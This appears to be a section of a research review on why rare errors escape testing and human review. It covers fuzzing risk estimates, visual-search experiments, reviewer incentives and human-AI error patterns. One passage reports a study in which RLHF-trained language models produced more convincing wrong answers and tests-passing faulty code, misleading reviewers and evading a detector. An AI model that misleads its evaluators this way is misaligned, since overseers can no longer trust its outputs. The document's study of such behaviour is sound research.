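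Böhme (2018) applied the method to fuzzing, a form of automated testing in which software generates huge numbers of inputs for a program and checks for crashes. The idea, presented in *STADS*, came from ecology, where researchers use the insects they have caught to estimate how many species they have missed. If the program has never crashed, there are no kinds of crash to count, so Böhme counts the different paths that inputs take through the code. A first crash would count as something new, so the chance of finding something new is an upper limit on the chance of a first crash.

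In Böhme's example, a fuzzer tested a widely used image-processing library for a week:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input finds a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

The expected wait for a new path rose from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes. By the end of the week the fuzzer had tried 973 million inputs without a crash, and Böhme estimated that it had found 99.7% of the paths it could ever find. That estimate covers only inputs this fuzzer could generate, and people who use or attack the library may send it others. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore describes the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor finds a weakness the assessor missed.

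The estimate can also be badly wrong even for the fuzzer's own inputs. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, note that one unusual input may reach a long stretch of new code at once. In their illustration, the hundredth test raises the number of code elements seen once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by 100 gives an impossible probability of more than 10. Instead, they count the tests that reach at least one such element, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, this cut the median error to about a fifth.

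Even the improved estimate predicts new code better than new bugs. On four programs with known bugs, its average error was between 38 and 348 times the true chance of finding another bug. It mostly overestimated that chance, because most new code contains no bug. A tester who relied on it would therefore test for longer than necessary.

Underestimating the remaining risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and make small changes to them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) explain in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that this raises the chance of finding a particular error as the test proceeds. Lee and Böhme tried one of the estimators designed for this situation and found it too low by a factor of at least a hundred on all eight programs, so a tester who relied on it would stop much too early.

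### The rising cost of new discoveries

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time, to measure how quickly new discoveries become rare. They then calculated what would have happened if more machines had shared the work. With 512 machines, a fuzzer would find in under a minute as many vulnerabilities as one machine had found in nearly six hours. But each doubling of the machines added only roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities, so the number of machines needed to find the next one grew exponentially.

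In their hypothetical example, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and repairs them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 5 million machines would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug in a month. The attacker would need about 250 million machines to find five more.

Böhme and Falk explain this by a heavy-tailed distribution of discovery probabilities, in which a few vulnerabilities are easy to find and a great many are extremely hard. After t tests, engineers have found most faults with rates above 1/t and few with lower rates. Running ten times as many tests lowers this boundary tenfold. In the simple case where every tenfold range of rates contains the same number of faults, each tenfold increase in testing reveals the same number of new faults.

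Reliability can still improve steadily even as each new fault takes more testing to find. When faults are spread in this way, the remaining failure rate is inversely proportional to the amount of testing, so ten times as many tests cut it tenfold. Each tenfold increase finds no more faults than the one before, but the faults left behind are ten times rarer. The improvement was smaller in Littlewood's command and control system, where nearly twelve times the testing cut the failure rate less than fourfold.

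How hard a fault is to find also depends on how people look for it. When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers about their results, several replied that better fuzzers would help more than additional machines. One said that a fuzzer that uses the grammar of a program's inputs can reach more code with a fraction of the computing power. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated machines sped up fuzzing by a factor greater than the number of machines, and suggests that this might undermine the exponential law.

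A better search may also reveal more faults than anyone thought existed. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models vulnerability discovery with a rate that keeps falling but has a long tail, so some vulnerabilities are found only after a very long time. In its scenarios, more creative methods find more vulnerabilities even when they work more slowly, and they keep finding them.

### When the survivors matter

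In Bishop and Bloomfield's model, more testing and repair always lower the expected failure rate, because each fault's expected contribution, λ × e^(−λt), falls as t increases. The fault records show that the remaining failures are harder to find and have more varied causes. Their total effect depends on how many faults survive, as with the thousand rare ones above, how much harm each failure does, and how much people use the program.

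Severity matters because ordinary testing finds faults in order of frequency, regardless of the damage they do. In that example, the 1-in-10,000 fault can be expected to cause 37 times as many failures after testing as any one of the rare faults. But a rare fault would do more harm overall if each of its failures did 100 times as much damage.

A rare fault can appear routinely when a program has many users. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years for one user will appear about once a year among 5,000 users. If the example program were used a million times a day, users would meet about 1,030 failures daily, from more than 600 different faults, even after 10,000 tests had cut the failure rate more than tenfold. The total number of failures would be higher than before testing only if people used the program about eleven times as much.

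### Where language models differ

Engineers usually repair ordinary software by changing a few lines, so it is reasonable to assume, as Bishop and Bloomfield do, that the remaining faults cause failures at the same rates as before. But retraining a language model to correct one kind of error changes numerical weights that the model also uses for other inputs. The retraining may remove the error or move it to inputs that the model used to handle correctly.

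Bishop and Bloomfield allow for bad repairs in ordinary software. If a repair introduces a new fault, only the tests since that repair count towards finding it, but such faults make little difference to the bound as testing continues. With a language model, retraining could in principle change every error at once. If a model had undergone a million tests before an update and 10,000 after it, the bound might then have to be calculated from the 10,000 alone, which would make it about 100 times higher. In practice many errors probably survive an update unchanged, so some of the earlier evidence should still count, but the fault records of ordinary software don't show how much.

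It is also less clear what counts as a fault in a language model. Littlewood notes that a program that fails on an input will normally fail on it every time until someone corrects the fault. A language model often chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly in a test and wrongly the next day. Its faults are also hard to count, so N has no definite meaning.

Good–Turing estimation depends less on these details. A tester needs only to sample inputs consistently and sort the wrong outputs into kinds. The estimate depends on how finely the outputs are sorted, and it applies only to the version of the model that produced them. The analogy with software repair is closest when developers leave the model unchanged and correct its output with ordinary code, such as a rule that rejects any invoice whose total doesn't match the sum of its lines.

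## Experiments on people looking for rare errors

Problem reports leave out the errors that nobody noticed, so we can't use them to work out how many errors a human checker misses. Psychologists measure misses directly by showing people pictures and asking whether each one contains a particular kind of object, the target. The target stands in for the error, and the share of pictures that contain one, called prevalence, stands in for the error rate p. Experimenters vary the prevalence and keep everything else the same, so they can isolate the effect of rarity.

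### The low-prevalence effect

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures somewhat like airport baggage x-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, used a similar design. Their volunteers looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, in groups of 3 to 18 blurred photographs of everyday objects. They could take as long as they liked, and the experimenters warned them when tools would be rare. The miss rate still tripled:

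| Experiment | Pictures with a target | Miss rate | Targets missed per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 50% | 7% | 35 |
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 1% | 30% | 3 |
| Fleck and Mitroff | 50% | 10% | 50 |
| Fleck and Mitroff | 10% | 19% | 19 |
| Fleck and Mitroff | 2% | 31% | 6 |

When targets became fifty times rarer in the 2005 experiment, the miss rate rose only about fourfold. It would have had to rise fiftyfold to keep the total number of misses the same, and the volunteers missed about one-twelfth as many targets overall. Even if they had missed every rare target, they would have missed only 10 per 1,000 pictures, compared with 35 when targets were common, so rarity alone could not have increased the total.

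Professionals can also miss more when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, in which half had cancer. The service had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than these six did. But the evidence from medicine is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large laboratory study of radiologists, published in 2003, that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. They suggest that radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an x-ray, are less prone to hasty answers than volunteers who spend under three seconds.

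Mitroff and Biggs report the largest effect in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which analysed millions of searches from a computer game in which players screen luggage. Of the 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players therefore missed the rarest kinds about nine times as often as these more common ones.

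This comes closer to break-even than the laboratory results. In 10,000 bags, players with those average miss rates would miss 11 of the 15 items of a kind that appeared in 0.15% of bags, but 8 of the 100 items of a kind that appeared in 1%. The example exaggerates the danger, because the ultra-rare kinds all appeared in less than 0.15% of bags and the common ones all in more than 1%. But it suggests that people who look for many kinds of error at once may neglect the rarest. Mitroff's explanation was that players adjusted their search to the frequency of each kind.

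### A higher threshold for saying "error"

Psychologists distinguish two reasons people miss a target, which are low sensitivity and a strict criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the person requires before reporting one.

Suppose a reviewer judges how wrong each output looks on a scale where correct outputs average 0 and wrong ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages is the reviewer's sensitivity. If the reviewer flags everything above 1, they will miss 16% of the errors and wrongly flag 16% of the correct outputs. If they raise the threshold to 1.5, they will wrongly flag only 7% of the correct outputs but miss 31% of the errors, nearly twice as many as before, even though their sensitivity hasn't changed.

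Raising the threshold can be sensible. If d is the sensitivity, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes of both kinds together is

d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − p)/p]

With d = 2, this threshold is 1 when half of the outputs are wrong and about 3.3 when 1% are. At 3.3, the reviewer misses 90% of the errors but makes only about 95 mistakes in 10,000 outputs. If they had kept the threshold at 1, they would have made nearly 1,600 mistakes, almost all of them false alarms. A reviewer who treats a false alarm as seriously as a miss will therefore let most rare errors through. They would keep the threshold at 1 only if they considered a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

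Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether people's criterion or their sensitivity changes when targets are rare. Each comparison was between a task where 40% to 60% of pictures contained a target and one where 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

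The shift was larger, by about one standard deviation, in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who are repeatedly told there was no target learn to expect none. The effect of feedback matters for reviewers of AI output, who seldom find out straight away what they missed. In recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the criterion rose only when people received feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead counted more borderline cases as targets as real ones became rare. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still saw the miss rate triple.

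The average shift is probably somewhat too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which often means weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Few studies tested rates below 1%, though a good AI system's error rate may well be that low.

### Stopping early and drifting off

People also search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look directly at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people answered an average of 231 milliseconds faster just before a target they missed than just before one they detected.

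Fleck and Mitroff thought that in many of these misses, people saw the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". They gave ten of their 20 volunteers a key to reverse the previous answer. These volunteers missed 10% of the rare tools, compared with 31% in the other group. Peltier and Becker (2017) note in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that later researchers could not repeat the result. An undo key seems to help in easy searches, where people recognise the target a moment too late, but to make little difference in harder ones.

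A third possibility is that people stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. A T appeared in half of the displays for some people and in a tenth for the others. After a quarter of the displays, the experimenters asked whether people had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare. Once the statistical model included mind wandering, adding how often targets appeared did little to improve its predictions.

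Despite the paper's title, Dewis and colleagues conclude that prevalence probably also has a direct effect, because the best model was only slightly better than the alternatives. Another reason for caution is that people in the low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering than the others on displays with a target, but not clearly so on displays without one. Whether the next display contains a T can't affect how much people's minds wander before they see it, but finding the T may have influenced how they answered the question. If so, part of the link between mind wandering and misses would run the other way, with misses affecting reports of mind wandering.

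*Error-prone states in visual search*, a reanalysis of several sets of search data, also points to lapses of attention. Errors followed soon after other errors more often than chance would produce, especially in tasks without feedback. If reviewers' misses cluster in the same way, a brief lapse could let several errors through.

### What several checkers can fix

Having several people check each item works best if they miss different errors. But people who all expect errors to be rare may all require stronger evidence before reporting one, which would make them more likely to miss the same errors.

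*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Companies use such labels to train AI systems. The 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed a blast, a cancerous cell. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images participants saw were test images with known answers, and participants received feedback only on these. Blasts made up 20% of the test images for half of the groups and 50% for the other half.

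When blasts made up 20% of the test images, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts among the images that needed labels. When Epping and colleagues combined nine people's yes-or-no answers, the miss rate fell to 28%. Pooling helped less than it would have if the nine had made their mistakes independently, in which case a majority vote would have missed between 17% and 27%. Some images were probably hard for everyone, which would limit the benefit of pooling in the same way as a shared bias.

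Pooling answers can increase the miss rate. Epping and colleagues reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which students missed 51.1% of blasts when only 10% of the images contained one. Groups of seven missed even more, because a majority vote strengthens whichever answer is more common. Once the average checker misses more than half of the errors, adding similar checkers makes the group miss more. This did not happen with the yes-or-no answers on the app, where most people caught most of the blasts.

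Two changes worked better than adding people. When half of the test images were blasts, people missed fewer of the blasts among the images that needed labels, although they also raised more false alarms. The other change was to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no and then correct it. If q is the stated probability that an image shows a blast, the corrected value q′ comes from

ln[q′/(1 − q′)] = α × ln[q/(1 − q)] + β

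where α and β are the values that best fit the answers on the test images. Epping and colleagues corrected each person's probabilities, averaged nine of them and then corrected the average. With 20% blasts in the test images, the groups then missed only about 9% of blasts, with false alarms on about 3% of the other cells. The last step was essential. Without it, the groups missed more than half, because their averages were consistently too low.

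Image classifiers trained on the labels also picked up the labellers' bias. Those trained on the pooled yes-or-no answers missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels themselves, and those trained on the corrected labels missed the fewest. But the correction requires items with known answers, and a company checking a very accurate system may have few known errors to use.

### Planted errors and other remedies

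Many obvious remedies have little effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in 2007, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. According to Peltier and Becker, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Chen and Howe (2016) describe the design in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The experimenters took a luggage-screening task with 1,000 pictures, 2% of which contained a target, and inserted ten blocks of 40 pictures, half of which contained one. People then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones, but they examined 40% more pictures and raised more false alarms.

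The benefit can outlast the burst. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reported that airport screeners who searched a set of bags with many weapons remained better at finding them when weapons became rare again. But Chen and Howe note that the benefit usually fades within a few dozen pictures, so an employer would have to keep repeating the bursts.

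Employers can also plant known targets in the work. Airports do this with software that projects pictures of weapons into x-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 people looked for a T or an O in 150 displays, each letter appearing in a tenth of them. Adding 50 displays with a planted target and feedback raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

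The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two letters, people became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes similar to the letter planted more often, but did not look at more shapes overall. Planting therefore works only for errors that someone has thought of. A company that planted subtotals in its invoices might help its reviewers catch subtotals but not payments to the wrong supplier.

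Planting targets also works less well when they are hard to tell from harmless objects. Chen and Howe compared it with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram and a third settle disagreements. In their alternative, one person read each picture and spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. With blurred discs that imitated tumours, people probably found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. They had only seven pairs of initial readers, all without medical training, so the exact figures are uncertain.

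Changing the instructions produced the most dramatic result. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes asking people to pick the object most like the target in every picture, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect, but it also meant that people picked a suspect in every picture without a target. Becker and colleagues cite a follow-up in which people then had to say whether the suspect was a target, and the effect returned.

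In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards varied between targets than when all targets earned the same reward. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence.

### Paying reviewers to stay attentive

Rewards in a laboratory are small, and an employer has to decide whether rewards are worth paying. In a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations, a reviewer's pay depends on whether the final work is accurate. The cost of keeping the reviewer attentive then grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of an error.

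A simple version shows why. Suppose that checking an invoice properly costs the reviewer a dollar's worth of effort and always reveals an error if there is one. The company pays a bonus B for every invoice that turns out to be correct, but cannot fine the reviewer for mistakes. A reviewer who approves invoices without looking still earns the bonus with probability 1 − p. Checking therefore adds only p × B to their expected pay, and they will bother only if

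p × B ≥ 1, so B ≥ 1/p

The company has to pay this bonus on practically every invoice, since careful checking makes them all correct. The bonus prevents an average loss of p × c per invoice, where c is the cost of an escaped error, so it pays for itself only if c is more than 1/p²:

| Error rate | Bonus per invoice | Cost per escaped error at which the bonus pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | $400 |
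| 1% | $100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Checking would be worthwhile at much lower costs per error of $20, $100 and $1,000 respectively. When the cost per error falls between the two figures in each case, a company that pays for accuracy would give up on reviews that are worth more than the effort they take.

The company could avoid much of this expense by paying for each error found instead. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reward would still have to be $1,000, but the company would pay it only once per 1,000 invoices, or $1 per invoice on average. The reviewer's income would depend heavily on luck, and someone would have to confirm each reported error.

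Audits help only if they reveal whether the reviewer did the work. An auditor who rechecks a few approved invoices will catch a careless reviewer only if one of those invoices contains an error, so when errors are rare, this kind of audit also gives reviewers less incentive to be careful. Checking whether the reviewer opened the original invoice can detect carelessness at any error rate.

Planted errors have the same advantage. If the company plants errors in 5% of the invoices and pays $20 for each one found, the reward averages $1 per invoice however accurate the program is. But the company also has to create the errors and remove any that reviewers miss. Reviewers must not be able to tell which errors were planted, and the reward gives them a reason to look only for the kinds of error that the company plants.

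If the company decides none of this is worth the money and stops reviewing, the miss rate rises to 100%. If reviewers had been catching 95% of errors, more errors would then escape than before unless the error rate had fallen at least twentyfold.

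## Experiments on errors that are hard to predict or hard to recognise

The visual search experiments mainly varied how often a target appeared. Other researchers have kept errors fairly common, which limits the low-prevalence effect, and studied where the errors occur or how convincing they look.

### An update that moves the errors

The predictability of errors matters most when reviewers can't judge an output by looking at it and have to decide which outputs to check. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game around that decision in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to inspect objects such as blue squares with the help of an AI that labelled each one defective or not defective. Players earned 4 cents when they accepted a correct label and lost 16 cents when they accepted a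 wrong one. They could instead press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned them nothing.

The researchers chose the true answers at random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could learn only which objects Marvin mislabelled, which might be every blue square and no others. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who accepted every label would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A player who knew which objects Marvin mislabelled, and pressed "compute" only for those, would average 3.2 cents a round.

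The game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These players scored higher than those who had no update. For others, Marvin began to err on objects it had got right before, and they did worse than players with no update, even though Marvin was now more accurate. Their results fell after the update and then levelled off as they learned the new pattern, but they didn't learn it soon enough to benefit from the higher accuracy within the game.

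The payoffs made it unlikely that the more accurate Marvin would raise players' earnings. Over the last 75 rounds, the update could add at most 15 cents to a perfect player's earnings, which is less than the cost of accepting one wrong label. A player who accepted three wrong labels while relearning would need about 240 rounds to earn back the loss. In a longer game, or one with smaller penalties for mistakes, the update might have raised earnings. But the design isolates predictability well, because wrong labels looked just like right ones and pressing "compute" never failed.

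### How many errors are new

Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = outputs that both versions get right / outputs that the old version got right

An update that introduces no new errors scores 1. To score ordinary retraining, the researchers compared a model trained on 200 examples with one trained on 5,000. They averaged the results over 500 runs for each of three tasks and two types of model. The middle column below shows the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case (such as a patient who died) above a randomly chosen negative one.

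| Task and type of model | Ranking quality, old and new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Loan default, logistic regression | 0.72, 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Loan default, neural network | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital, logistic regression | 0.68, 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital, neural network | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.76 |

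In the worst case, the new model got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. But the new model may have been less accurate overall, even though it ranked patients better. If the old model was wrong about 30% of patients, for example, the new one must have been wrong about at least 42%. The old models had also learned from only 200 examples, and an update to a well-trained model would probably score higher.

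The score is less informative when both versions are very accurate. The newer invoice program would score 0.99, since it correctly reads 9,405 of the 9,500 invoices that the older one read correctly. Yet 95 of its 100 errors would be on invoices that the older program got right. The share of errors that are new is a better guide to whether reviewers' old habits will still work.

Developers can discourage new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty so that a mistake on an example the old model got right counts 1 + λ times as much as any other mistake, where the developer chooses λ. With logistic regression, they could generally raise compatibility with the old model somewhat without losing much performance, but raising it further reduced performance more.

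### Patterns that people can learn

Players can adapt to an error pattern only if they can identify it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues used the same game to compare error patterns, with 25 workers playing each version. Players scored higher when Marvin made mistakes on one kind of object, such as red squares, than on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, which made more error patterns possible.

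The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. In versions where Marvin was wrong about 70%, 85% or 100% of the objects that fitted the pattern and never wrong about the rest, the share of players who chose correctly rose over time and reached 100%. In another version, where Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, the share stayed close to 50% throughout.

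Those scattered errors made the pattern harder to learn, but also less useful. Accepting a label outside the pattern earned 4 cents when Marvin was always right there, but only 1 cent on average when it was wrong 15% of the time. Even players who had noticed the pattern may therefore have pressed "compute" more often, because they had less to gain from trusting Marvin. Bansal and colleagues also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. Some of those workers may have tried but failed to learn, so the results may overstate how well people learn error patterns.

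Players learned by making mistakes. One accepted wrong labels on small red circles and then on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to realise that Marvin was wrong about all small circles. With errors in a fifth of rounds, 45 rounds would contain about nine errors. At an error rate of 1%, a user would need about 900 outputs to see nine errors, and would have to find out that each one was wrong. The weak spots of a more accurate system can therefore be harder to learn, even if their pattern is simple.

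Users also start with expectations about how an AI will perform. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer sets of 12 trivia questions and guess how many they and a partner had got right. On average, people who received no feedback guessed that an AI partner had got 3.0 more questions right than they had, compared with 0.8 more for a human partner. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic. That expectation suits a system whose errors are scattered across topics, but a user who holds it may be slow to notice when errors cluster in particular topics. People who saw the true scores after every set made most of their adjustments within the first four to six sets.

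Explaining how a system works may not help people catch its errors. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. People with a structural picture of the system understood it better but left more grammatical errors in their letters. They also found the system more usable, so they may have trusted it too much.

### Surprising errors and willingness to use the tool

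If unpredictable errors made people avoid a tool, those errors would do less harm. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea in a preregistered experiment with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. For half of the groups, the failures were on the simplest diagrams, where people would least expect them, and for the other half they were on the most complex ones.

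Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance seemed worth. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. They averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard error was about 1 cent, so a true gap of more than 3 or 4 cents is unlikely.

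This result is evidence against the idea that people avoid a tool because its failures seem unlike human ones, though there were hints of such an effect. Failures on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones did. Among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures on easy diagrams also bid less than those who saw five on hard ones.

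The result doesn't contradict the Marvin experiments, because the two patterns were about equally easy to learn. A tool that fails on all the simplest diagrams surprises people at first, but its errors are predictable once they notice the pattern. Anthis and colleagues make this point and propose an experiment with errors that are random or tied to something people rarely notice. They expect such errors to reduce use more. The experiments also measured different things. Bids show how much people want to use a tool, whereas Marvin's players earned money by knowing when not to trust it. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

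Bids also changed little with the number of failures. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, each chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. Bids differed by only 6 cents, rather than 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted their own skill. Even so, people may not reduce their use of an unreliable tool, or increase their use of a good one, as much as its error rate justifies.

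### Training on human approval

The most direct experiment on plausible errors concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. The researchers compared small language models before and after RLHF, using programming problems and questions about long passages.

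For the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

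Training raised reviewers' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how many answers were correct. To compare miss rates, Wen and colleagues used only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the difference. They tried two sources of approval for the reading task, one based on judgements of similar answers and one on ratings from a public chatbot site. The last column is calculated from the break-even condition.

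| Task | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Fall in error rate needed to offset the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 37% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 33% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 38% |

Since the error rate barely moved, reviewers would have let through roughly 50% to 60% more errors than before. If the training method had also cut errors by 40%, they would have let through fewer than before.

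Reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when checking the trained model's programs, so they had not simply become lazier. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, but afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the reviewer's first test, whereas some from the trained model passed every test the reviewer wrote. One of these passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so reviewers had to rely more on testing.

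A comparison run suggests that rewarding human approval was the cause. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correct answers, it answered correctly more often, and its wrong answers misled reviewers far less often. But the wrong answers changed in several ways at once, including their evidence, logic and readability, so the experiment doesn't show which of these made them convincing.

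The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), far more than most people can read carefully in three minutes, so reviewers had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming result is limited because Wen and colleagues trained the model to pass something very close to the reviewers' own check, and developers may not do this so directly in practice. Reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

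Wen and colleagues also tried an automated detector that searches a model's internal activity for signs of wrong answers. Other researchers had found it almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on programs from a model trained with RLHF. Tests with planted errors may therefore overstate how well a checker will find errors that arise by accident.

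### Reviewers of plausible code

AI reviewers can run tests and read code much faster than the students could, but they also miss plausible errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models to review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a recheck of the labels. The models could run the code and write their own tests, and the researchers varied how much effort the models put in.

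| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Shen and colleagues found that about a sixth of the Django changes that pass the standard tests fail the stricter ones. If reviewers received that mix and rejected correct changes at the average rate of about 9%, the lowest miss rate in the table would leave about 9% of accepted changes wrong, compared with 17% before review. Review therefore reduced the risk considerably but was far from reliable.

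The true miss rates may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter tests may check for something the original request did not require, so accepting these changes could be reasonable. With those 32 excluded, the data no longer supported the finding that high effort lets fewer errors through. The sample also contained no obviously wrong changes for comparison, so the experiment measures how often reviewers miss plausible errors but not how much plausibility contributes to the misses.

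*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) comes closer to that comparison, though each experiment used only five short programs, each with one planted bug. One set had textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years. Another had bugs that broke only the conventions of a particular field, such as an insurance calculation that treats every year as 365 days long. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was and which company's model did the review. In one case, the reviewer raised a plausible concern that was not the planted bug. Plausibility therefore depends on what the checker knows as well as on the output, and an insurance specialist might immediately spot a bug that looks fine to any programmer.

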